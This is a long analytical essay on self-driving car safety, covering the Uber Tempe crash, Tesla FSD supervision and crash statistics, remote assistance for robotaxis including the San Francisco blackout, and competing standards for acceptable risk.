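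With both systems held back, Uber was relying on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. The investigators found that she had a clear view of Herzberg throughout, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing in the middle of the road, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The argument for supervision is that a person can deal with situations that the software cannot, and an attentive operator could have done so here.

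Uber did little to make sure that its operators were watching. It had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, but over about eleven months they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so Uber could have foreseen this operator's behaviour.

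### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly for chemical plants and power stations. She pointed out that designers who automate a process because people are unreliable leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. This usually means watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. Even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

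Overtrust fits the Tempe crash better than this loss of vigilance, which probably wasn't the problem because the operator was already looking down at the console before the car reached a public road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and cited research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

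This means that part of any improvement in the machine can be lost through worse supervision. If M is the rate at which the machine would crash alone, and c is the share of those crashes that the supervisor prevents, the two together crash at the rate

S = M × (1 − c)

Suppose an automated car would crash ten times in a million miles on its own, and a human supervisor prevents 90 per cent of those crashes, leaving one. If developers make the machine ten times better, but the supervisor relaxes and prevents only half of the crashes, the rate falls to 0.5 per million miles. The car is then only twice as safe, despite the tenfold improvement in the machine. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured well what share of crashes supervisors prevent for any car on the road.

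After noticing a problem, a supervisor still has to understand the situation and act. Bainbridge observed that operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little information, and may also have lost some skill after long periods of watching. Drivers can see most of the relevant information through the windscreen, but this helps only if they have been looking. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) compared where people looked in a driving simulator during manual driving, automated driving and the transitions between them. During automated driving, they checked the speedometer less often and looked at a tablet more often than during manual driving. During the transitions, their gaze shifted more often, particularly to the road and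 the tablet, which suggests that they were catching up on what they had missed. The study can't show how well they would have handled an emergency, because where people look doesn't show how much they have understood.

An alert helps a great deal. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A car at 72 kilometres per hour covers 60 metres in that time, which is acceptable if the road ahead is clear. But the software can warn only about problems it has detected. Bainbridge concluded that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Strauch's later review, which reuses her title, *Ironies of Automation*, found the problems still unresolved.

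### Cameras that watch the driver

Millions of car owners now supervise automated driving, as Uber's paid operators did. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that can drive most of a trip while the owner watches, and Nebot and Berrio Perez report that several other manufacturers planned similar products from 2026. Carmakers use driver monitoring to try to keep these owners attentive.

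Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes a driver-monitoring system that uses a cabin camera and sensors that detect force on the steering wheel. A neural network estimates where the driver is looking from their eyes and head position. If the driver looks away for too long, the car issues increasingly urgent warnings, ending with an instruction to take over immediately. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop. The system can therefore respond while a driver is looking at a phone, which Uber's cabin cameras could not do because they only made recordings that a manager might watch later.

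It is harder to say how much difference a human supervisor makes. Tesla found that in late 2025 only 0.6 per cent of lane changes under FSD in North America came within seven seconds of a request for the driver to look at the road, and it takes this as a sign that drivers are attentive. But that is about 3.1 million of 513 million lane changes in two months, and the figure can only include inattention that the monitor detected. One exemption Tesla wants from European rules would let the car begin such manoeuvres even when it has just warned the driver.

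Tesla also measured a third as many fatigue events per mile on highways with FSD as in manual driving. In its European test cars, drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before 92 per cent of right-hand lane changes with FSD and 81 per cent without. These results count against the idea that supervision always makes people careless. However, the test drivers were Tesla staff, and the fatigue figures may reflect when owners choose to switch FSD on. None of the comparisons is between drivers with and without monitoring, so they don't measure the effect of monitoring itself. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the system is permissive enough to stay engaged when drivers are inattentive, and cites anecdotal reports of people using it to drive home drunk.

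### What Tesla's supervised record measures

Tesla says that cars using FSD crash much less often than cars without it. It reports the following numbers of major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025, counting a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deployed.

| Type of road | FSD (Supervised) | Newer Teslas, driven manually | Older Teslas without active safety features |
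|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.643 |
| Arterial (main roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 1.390 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.483 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 2.058 |

How much safer FSD appears depends heavily on the baseline. Tesla's best-known claims, "7x fewer major collisions" in late 2025 and nine times fewer by November 2026, compare FSD with an average for all American vehicles, which are more than 12 years old on average and often lack automatic braking. Koopman points out that testing whether FSD helps requires comparing it with a similar Tesla driven manually. In the 2025 highway figures, that comparison reduces the advantage from about 5.9 times to 1.8. Tesla also had to estimate the national average. It used government data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, then split the average between highways and other roads using the proportions from its own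 manually driven fleet. Some towed cars have no airbag deployment, so the average includes crashes that Tesla would not count as major in its own cars.

The middle column is a fairer comparison, but drivers also use FSD on easier roads. Highways made up 63 per cent of FSD miles and 46 per cent of manual miles. Across all roads, the table's data give 0.20 major collisions per million miles with FSD and 0.51 without, which is 61 per cent lower with FSD. If FSD had kept its collision rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as the manual fleet, its overall rate would have been 0.26, or 48 per cent lower than the manual rate.

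That is still a large difference, and some of it may well be real. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and calls the results "observational associations" rather than causal estimates. When a driver takes over in fog or low sun, the dangerous mile that follows counts as manual driving instead of FSD. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before it, while the US reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them.

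Outsiders can do little to check Tesla's safety figures. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had withheld the description of what happened from 99.9 per cent of its reports to the US road safety regulator. The Dutch vehicle authority took part in an audit of the 2025 data, which gives some reason to trust the crash counts, but an audit can't correct for differences in when and where people drive. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported that researchers had criticised the figures Tesla gave to Sweden and the Netherlands. Those figures helped to secure Dutch approval, according to *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026).

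The trend is also disputed. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 414 airbag crashes off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier. It argued that crashes were growing faster than miles driven. Over about the same period, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent, which would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

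### Would the same car be safe alone?

Even a perfect comparison would measure a car and a driver together. In defending FSD to regulators, Tesla argues that the system shouldn't be judged only on how it drives, because its safety also depends on the driver's ability to take over. It describes technology used "to augment, rather than replace, human oversight". If that is right, FSD's safety record with a driver can't show that the car would be safe without one.

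The equation above gives very different collision rates for the car alone, depending on what share of collisions its drivers prevent. The adjusted rate for supervised FSD is 0.26 major collisions per million miles. If drivers prevent half of the collisions that the car would otherwise have, the car alone would have 0.52, about the same as a manually driven Tesla. If they prevent 90 per cent, it would have 2.6, about five times as many. The real gap would be smaller, since no driver could have prevented some of these collisions, such as those in which another car runs into the Tesla from behind. But in this calculation FSD alone matches manual driving only if drivers prevent no more than about 48 per cent, and the crash figures do not record the share they prevent.

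Tesla also reports more than 793,000 miles of European testing without a collision caused by FSD. This is better evidence about the machine because the test drivers intervene as little as possible, but they can still prevent a crash. The distance is also short enough that the true rate could be as high as about 3.8 collisions per million miles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Manually driven Teslas in North America have about 2.1, including minor collisions. Tesla's robotaxis, which now run without a supervisor inside, will provide more direct evidence.

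A human supervisor probably prevents more harm than they cause, even if they look at the road only two-thirds of the time. Some people argue that removing the supervisor can make a car safer, but if the car is otherwise unchanged, this would be true only if supervisors caused more crashes than they prevented. Supervisors do cause some crashes. The NTSB found that in one of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. But the swerve may have prevented a head-on collision, and in most of the other cases someone else hit the test car.

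The argument is much stronger if removing the supervisor forces the company to build a different machine. Uber's engineers could delay the brakes and switch off Volvo's system because they expected a person to step in. Without that person, those decisions would have been very hard to defend, and the Volvo simulation suggests that an ordinary emergency braking system would have done better than Uber's software and a distracted human together. An unsupervised car can therefore be safer than a supervised one, but only if it crashes less often by itself than the earlier car did with its driver's help. It must respond to dangers that develop within seconds, and either handle the fog and glare in which drivers used to take over or recognise those conditions and stop.

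Uber made some of these changes after the crash. Its software no longer delayed emergency braking and kept an object's movement history when the object's classification changed, and Volvo's braking system stayed on. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber still put two people in each car and limited the cars to 25 miles per hour when it returned to public roads in December 2018.

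## What human help remains after the driver has gone?

Companies that remove the driver from a vehicle keep staff on duty elsewhere to help it. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how these staff work. The replies include *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks. Six companies say their staff only advise the vehicle, while Tesla's staff can also drive it.

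### A request for advice

A driverless car may come up behind a removal van that is blocking its lane and be unable to tell whether the van is about to move. Nobody is watching the car, so its software has to request help. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that its cars may request help even when they could confidently go on. Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl by the time they request it.

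The company's system passes the request to an available employee with the right training. The employee looks through the car's cameras. At Zoox, they can also listen through the car's microphones and see the car's planned actions. The request often includes a plan, such as pulling out around the van, which the employee can approve or replace with another path. Other requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty.

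The employee has no steering wheel or brake pedal, and the software checks any suggestion against what the sensors currently detect. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. After answering, the employee returns to a pool to wait for the next car.

According to Waymo, human helpers take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a vehicle's request, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. That is too slow to help when a pedestrian has just stepped out, and Waymo says the advice isn't meant for such cases. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

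### Driving from a distance

Remote driving depends much more on the radio link. Pictures take time to reach the driver, and commands take time to reach the car, which keeps moving meanwhile. Tesla didn't tell Markey how long its delay is. One example comes from Motional, which reported delays of 300 milliseconds from the car to its staff and 80 milliseconds back, although it does not drive its cars remotely.

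At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 5.3 metres during a delay of 380 milliseconds. If the remote driver takes one second to react, it travels another 13.9 metres. If a pedestrian was 20 metres ahead at the start of the delay, the car is less than a metre away from them when it begins to brake. At 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour), the car stops after about 7.6 metres, having travelled 1.7 metres during the delay, 4.5 during the reaction and 1.4 while braking hard.

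Tesla lets its remote drivers move a car at up to 10 miles per hour. They can take control only when the car is at or below 2 miles per hour, and Tesla calls remote driving a last resort for moving a car that is stuck in a bad place. Waymo has a more limited tool, which lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

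Tesla has told the US road safety regulator about five collisions in which a remote employee was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) adds the two from August.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
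| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, while squeezed between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 |

The first two cars had a safety monitor aboard but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The last three collisions damaged only property. Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert points out, because a takeover that went well would not be in them. Tesla does not publish the number of successful takeovers, so nobody outside the company can say whether five collisions is a lot.

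In most of the narratives, the car was already stuck, so the remote driver began with a manoeuvre that the software had not attempted or had failed to make. Delay can't explain much of the Dallas collision, because at 0.4 miles per hour a car moves only about 7 centimetres in 380 milliseconds. A poor view of the gap seems a more likely cause. The speed limit keeps the damage small but doesn't ensure that the remote driver drives well.

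Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. That is consistent with what both companies say about their staff, but it doesn't rule out that advice from those staff contributed to a crash.

### How many people, and where they are

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, a ratio that Waymo doesn't publish. The number of cars in service per assistant must be lower, because some cars are always charging or parked.

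These figures are good evidence that nobody is secretly watching every trip. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars made about 400,000 trips a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each trip.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report that Markey's office wrote from the replies and further correspondence, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Motional came closest, saying that requests about unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of the total in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but these shares don't show whether the total number of requests fell. The companies were more open about where their staff work and the delay on the link.

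| Company | Location of staff | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad (medians) | 9 hours |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | 7.75 hours |
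| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to staff, 80 back | Not stated |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not stated |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | Not stated |

About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with staff abroad. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and training in local road rules, while a team in the United States deals with collisions and other emergencies. Markey's office objects to the extra 100 milliseconds of delay and to the lack of an American licence. The delay seems a weak objection, since an answer takes seconds anyway. The lack of an American licence is a better one, because an assistant may have to judge what American traffic law requires.

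### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the early days of the service, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

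A modest overload is enough to cause this. Suppose 70 assistants, the number Waymo gave two months later, take 30 seconds over each request. The other numbers in this example are invented. Together the assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute, so after twenty minutes 1,200 requests are outstanding and a car that has just asked will wait almost nine minutes. An average such as 43 cars per assistant is reassuring only while the cars need help at different times.

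Waymo wrote that the backlog "in some cases" led to delays that added to congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, described much worse disruption in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. It said more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

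Some of the stalled cars were blocking other stalled cars. Stanford CIS observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The power outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching remote staff. However, Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its explanation.

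Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although making the cars request remote help was also a design decision. Waymo suspended its service during the outage and afterwards began sending its cars information about power failures so they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first and gave its emergency dispatchers more training. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how many cars each remote worker serves or when it would add capacity.

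Sending the cars better information is probably a better remedy than hiring more staff, because a staff large enough for the worst day would have little to do on other days. But this remedy is specific to power failures. In an earthquake or a flood, cars across the whole fleet would face situations that nobody has prepared them to handle without help.

### Is a car that asks for help driverless?

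The companies answer that advice is not supervision, because the assistant neither watches for danger nor steps in. If the car must remain safe when the link fails or nobody picks up, the assistant's role is to keep the service running, and a slow or absent assistant causes delays. SAE International's definitions support this distinction by allowing a Level 4 system to receive advice.

Markey's office replies that cars which often need help are less autonomous than their makers suggest, and that the help itself can be wrong. The companies say their software would reject dangerous advice. This is believable for a hazard the sensors can detect, such as the cyclist in Waymo's example, but less so for a scene the car needs help interpreting, because software that cannot interpret a scene is poorly equipped to detect an assistant's mistake about it. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car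 illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

Even careful staff would make such mistakes regularly in a large fleet. If assistants answered a question on one Waymo trip in ten and got one answer in a thousand wrong, the software would receive 40 wrong answers a week. Most would probably be harmless, but a safety case would need evidence about how often assistants err and how often the software catches their mistakes. It would also need evidence about workload, since tired or hurried people are likely to make more errors.

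Whether a car is safe without an answer from remote staff also depends on whose safety counts. A car that stops and waits at a dark intersection may protect its passengers while blocking an ambulance behind it. San Francisco's experience suggests that remote staff aren't needed to prevent most collisions, but that the city needs them, or some substitute, when many cars stop in the road. A car that takes advice can fairly be called driverless, but the argument for its safety has to include the people who advise it.

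While a Tesla employee is steering the car remotely, it has a human driver. Motorhead notes that Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five collisions. Motorhead accepts that occasional remote driving doesn't rule out Level 4, which seems correct provided the car can reach a safe stop before the person takes over.

### Rules for remote staff

California's April 2026 rules make the same distinction. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's licence. The rules also set training standards for both. Like a test driver in the car, a remote driver must hold a licence for the type of vehicle and have a record free of certain traffic violations.

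The first draft required a permit for assistants too. California DMV dropped that requirement after companies objected that assistants do not perform the driving task. Another objection was that permits would be a burden because these workers often change jobs. High turnover could equally be a reason for closer checks, since it means more assistants are new.

None of these conditions limits how many cars one person may serve, but other rules address the consequences of having too few people. Companies must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026). They must also report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long each lasted and whether several of their cars stopped at once, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*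 (2026).

This should show how often remote drivers have to move stuck cars out of traffic lanes in California. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. The figures would leave out a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for advice and then drives off by itself, as many of the cars that stalled in San Francisco may have done.

The US has no federal standard for remote assistance. After the power failure, Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. Markey has called for federal oversight, as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office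 wants clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further, and says remote staff should generally hold a US driver's licence, which would affect about half of Waymo's assistants.

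## How safe is safe enough?

Safety benchmarks of the kind Markey's office wants have to state how much harm a driverless fleet may do. Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and they call a system safe when the remaining risk is acceptable. Zero risk is impossible on public roads, because developers can't foresee every situation. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) identifies passages in German regulation that would require zero risk if read literally, which would ban the cars the regulation is meant to permit. The rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable is called an acceptance criterion, and the same fleet can meet one of the main criteria and fail another.

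### One fleet, four standards

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles a year in one city and has 14 crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Human drivers would have 20 over the same distance on the same streets. All numbers in this example are invented.

Positive risk balance requires the fleet to cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. A German government ethics commission set this condition in 2017, and *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that it has guided the German car industry since. The fleet meets the condition because it has 30 per cent fewer serious crashes than the average driver.

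A stricter standard compares the fleet with a careful and competent driver. UK law uses this standard, and the government notes that such a driver is safer than the average one. Suppose drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for 10 per cent of the human miles and 11 of the 20 crashes. Everyone else has nine crashes in 90 million miles, or 10 per 100 million. The fleet has 14, so it fails. In practice this benchmark is hard to calculate, because crash records show who was drunk when they crashed but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

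The third standard, common in British safety regulation, is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company has to keep making improvements until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents. Suppose three of the 14 crashes happen because the cars pass parked vans too fast, and slowing down would prevent all three but cost $3 million a year in longer trips. If a serious crash is valued at $1 million, that cost is probably reasonable, so the fleet fails the standard until it slows down. ALARP probably wouldn't require an extra sensor that costs $60 million a year and prevents one crash.

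The last standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen explain that the US regulator mostly applies it to particular features, by seeking a recall when a dangerous behaviour is discovered. If two of the 14 crashes happened because the software failed to recognise a stopped school bus, the fleet would fail because of that fault, however good its total was. UN and EU rules instead define unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven vehicle, as Nolte and colleagues show, so under those rules the fleet fails because 14 is more than 10.

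If the company fixes both faults, the fleet has nine serious crashes a year and passes all four tests, unless another cheap improvement is available. The American version of the last standard can also be too lenient. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. It might crash more than the average driver without having any single defect that a regulator could order the company to fix.

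### The argument for starting early

The best-known case for accepting a modest improvement is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND compared policies for releasing automated cars. Their argument depends on roughly these premises:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people, more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016.
2. A car that is 10 per cent safer than the average driver saves lives as soon as it replaces human driving.
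3. Wide use gives developers more experience, so the cars improve faster.
4. People will adopt the cars and go on using them after the first deaths.
5. The best policy is the one under which the fewest people die.

If all five are true, governments should allow the cars when they are 10 per cent safer and not wait for 75 or 90 per cent. The model behind the argument calculates deaths each year from assumptions, not predictions, about how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. Kalra and Groves ran the model with 500 combinations of assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the long term in every one.

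RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which account for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years and save 580,000 lives. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, and says that this did not influence the report.

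A simplified calculation shows which premises matter most. It holds road deaths at 37,000 a year, assumes that automated cars' share of traffic grows by the same amount each year, and gives every automated car the latest software. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that traffic would grow, but the ratio between the totals for early and late release is almost the same.

| Release | What happens next | Lives saved by 2070 |
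|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90 per cent safer by 2035 | 777,000 |
| 2020 | 90 per cent safer only by 2040 | 760,000 |
| 2020 | Never more than 10 per cent safer | 89,000 |
| 2020 | Public anger takes the cars off the road from 2025 to 2045 | 280,000 |
| 2040 | 90 per cent safer from the start | 400,000 |

Faster learning saves only 17,000 more lives, because few autonomous cars are on the road in the years when it makes a difference. Early release saves more lives than waiting mainly because the cars already account for 40 per cent of traffic by 2040. It saves fewer if the cars never get much better, or if the public turns against them for long enough.

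The premise about learning therefore matters less than it seems to, and it looks weaker than it did in 2017. RAND reasoned that small test fleets gather experience too slowly. But Waymo, which reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. If its figures are right, a company can make a car much more than 10 per cent safer before the technology is in wide use. The learning argument also leaves out a risk of wide use. Koopman and Widen point out that when every car runs the same software, the whole fleet can learn, but one faulty update can cause crashes across the fleet.

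The second premise holds only if someone can tell when a car has become 10 per cent safer. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to do this. A regulator who sets the threshold at 10 per cent and slightly misjudges a car's safety could approve one that is worse than the average driver.

### Does trust survive the first deaths?

Kalra herself warned that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. There is some evidence of such backlashes. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites American Automobile Association figures showing that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 per cent in October 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, the month after the Tempe crash. Auto Service World's *Trust is up, but fear persists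 for self-driving vehicles* reported that about six in ten drivers were afraid in 2025, so the increase seems to have faded.

So far, a bad crash has tended to stop only the company involved. Uber took its cars off public roads for most of 2018, and Cruise suspended its service after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, while other companies carried on. That is better for the RAND argument than Kalra feared, but the fleets were small, and a series of deaths in a large fleet might stop other companies too.

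Companies may make the reaction worse by selling the cars as life-savers. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments on "betrayal aversion", the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one that was safer overall, with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself.

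### What an average can hide

Under RAND's last premise, every death counts equally, so only the total matters. Suppose that in the invented city, five of the human drivers' 20 crashes injure pedestrians and 15 injure people in vehicles. Of the driverless fleet's 14 crashes, eight injure pedestrians, including those beside the parked vans and school buses, and six injure people in vehicles. Serious crashes have fallen by 30 per cent, but crashes that injure pedestrians have risen by 60 per cent.

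Koopman imagines an extreme case in which all American cars become driverless and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he doubts that the public would accept it and thinks they would be right not to. He uses the example to argue that people care about who dies and how, as well as how many.

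How a crash happens also matters in law. Koopman and the legal scholar Widen argue that courts judge a driver on the facts of each case, so someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If an autonomous car runs a red light and kills someone, they want it held to the same standard as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible.

The average is also open to dispute. Koopman (2024) reports that 28 per cent of American road deaths involve alcohol, 26 per cent speeding and 9 per cent distraction, categories that can overlap. A car that merely matches this record is much worse than a sober, attentive driver. A car's safety equipment can also make its driving software look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic braking makes a new car much safer and the automated driving then cancels part of the gain. The car is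 still safer than the average vehicle, but it would be safer with a person driving and the automatic braking on.

Koopman instead proposes separate thresholds. A fleet would have to be no worse than comparable human drivers overall, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, drive defensively, obey the rules of the road, and have no unresolved defects. Exceeding one threshold could not make up for failing another. Once a fleet met them all, there would be no reason to hold it back until it was perfect.

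One reply is that strict thresholds can lead to more deaths. In the example of the schoolchildren, going back to human drivers would kill 30,000 more people a year. I think this is a serious objection to banning the fleet, but a weak one to making the company fix the fault or keep its cars away from schools until it does. The company can also be held liable for a negligent death without taking the fleet off the road. Defenders of the cars can also point to Waymo's figures, which show a larger reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians than in injury crashes overall.

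Drunk drivers may also belong in the comparison. If a robotaxi takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk, comparing it with a sober driver understates the benefit, because it replaces driving far worse than average. If it replaces a bus, comparing it with any car driver overstates the benefit. Koopman wants to count harm per person as well as per mile, since cheap robotaxis could increase traffic. If the cars were 20 per cent safer per mile but people travelled 30 per cent further, total harm would rise by 4 per cent. A reader of his essay replied that extra trips have value too, and that society rightly refuses to enforce a 40-mile-per-hour limit on motorways even though it would reduce crashes.

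### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that a 10 per cent improvement would satisfy very few people. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people, in the Chinese city of Tianjin according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018). Each person rated the acceptability of various levels of traffic risk for either human-driven or self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu compared the two groups and estimated that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu cautioned that a single survey was not conclusive.

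Shariff and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, with 1,745 people, only 11 per cent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought 66 per cent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving highly wanted the car to be safer, which suggests that overconfidence explains part of the demand for safety.

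The third study, with 1,925 people, tested this by telling half of them that most people overrate themselves. On average, their estimate of their own driving fell from safer than 73 per cent of drivers to safer than 61 per cent. They then demanded less of a human taxi driver, but what they demanded of a self-driving car did not change significantly. Overconfidence may therefore not be the main cause, and correcting it probably won't make people accept the cars sooner.

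All these answers concern hypothetical cars, and stated thresholds may not predict what people do. Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes would already make its cars more than five times as safe as human drivers. Yet in August 2025, 78 per cent of 1,002 American adults told YouGov that they would choose a taxi with a human driver at the same price and convenience, and only 9 per cent would choose a driverless one. Riding in a driverless car may affect people's attitudes more than safety statistics do. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 40 per cent of those who had ridden in one were very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who hadn't. Some of that gap must be because people who were already comfortable were more likely to try one.

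### People who never agreed to the risk

Passengers accept the risk of a driverless car in return for a trip, but pedestrians bear some of that risk without being asked. Koopman imagines a world in which wealthy passengers face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. By his figures for the United States, total road deaths would still fall by more than 40 per cent.

Nobody could get consent from every pedestrian, and society does not require it before licensing a 16-year-old to drive. One substitute is collective consent through public rules. In a UT Austin survey, three in four Americans said that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. AI Online reported a poll in which 81 per cent of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61 per cent said minimum government safety rules would address their concerns.

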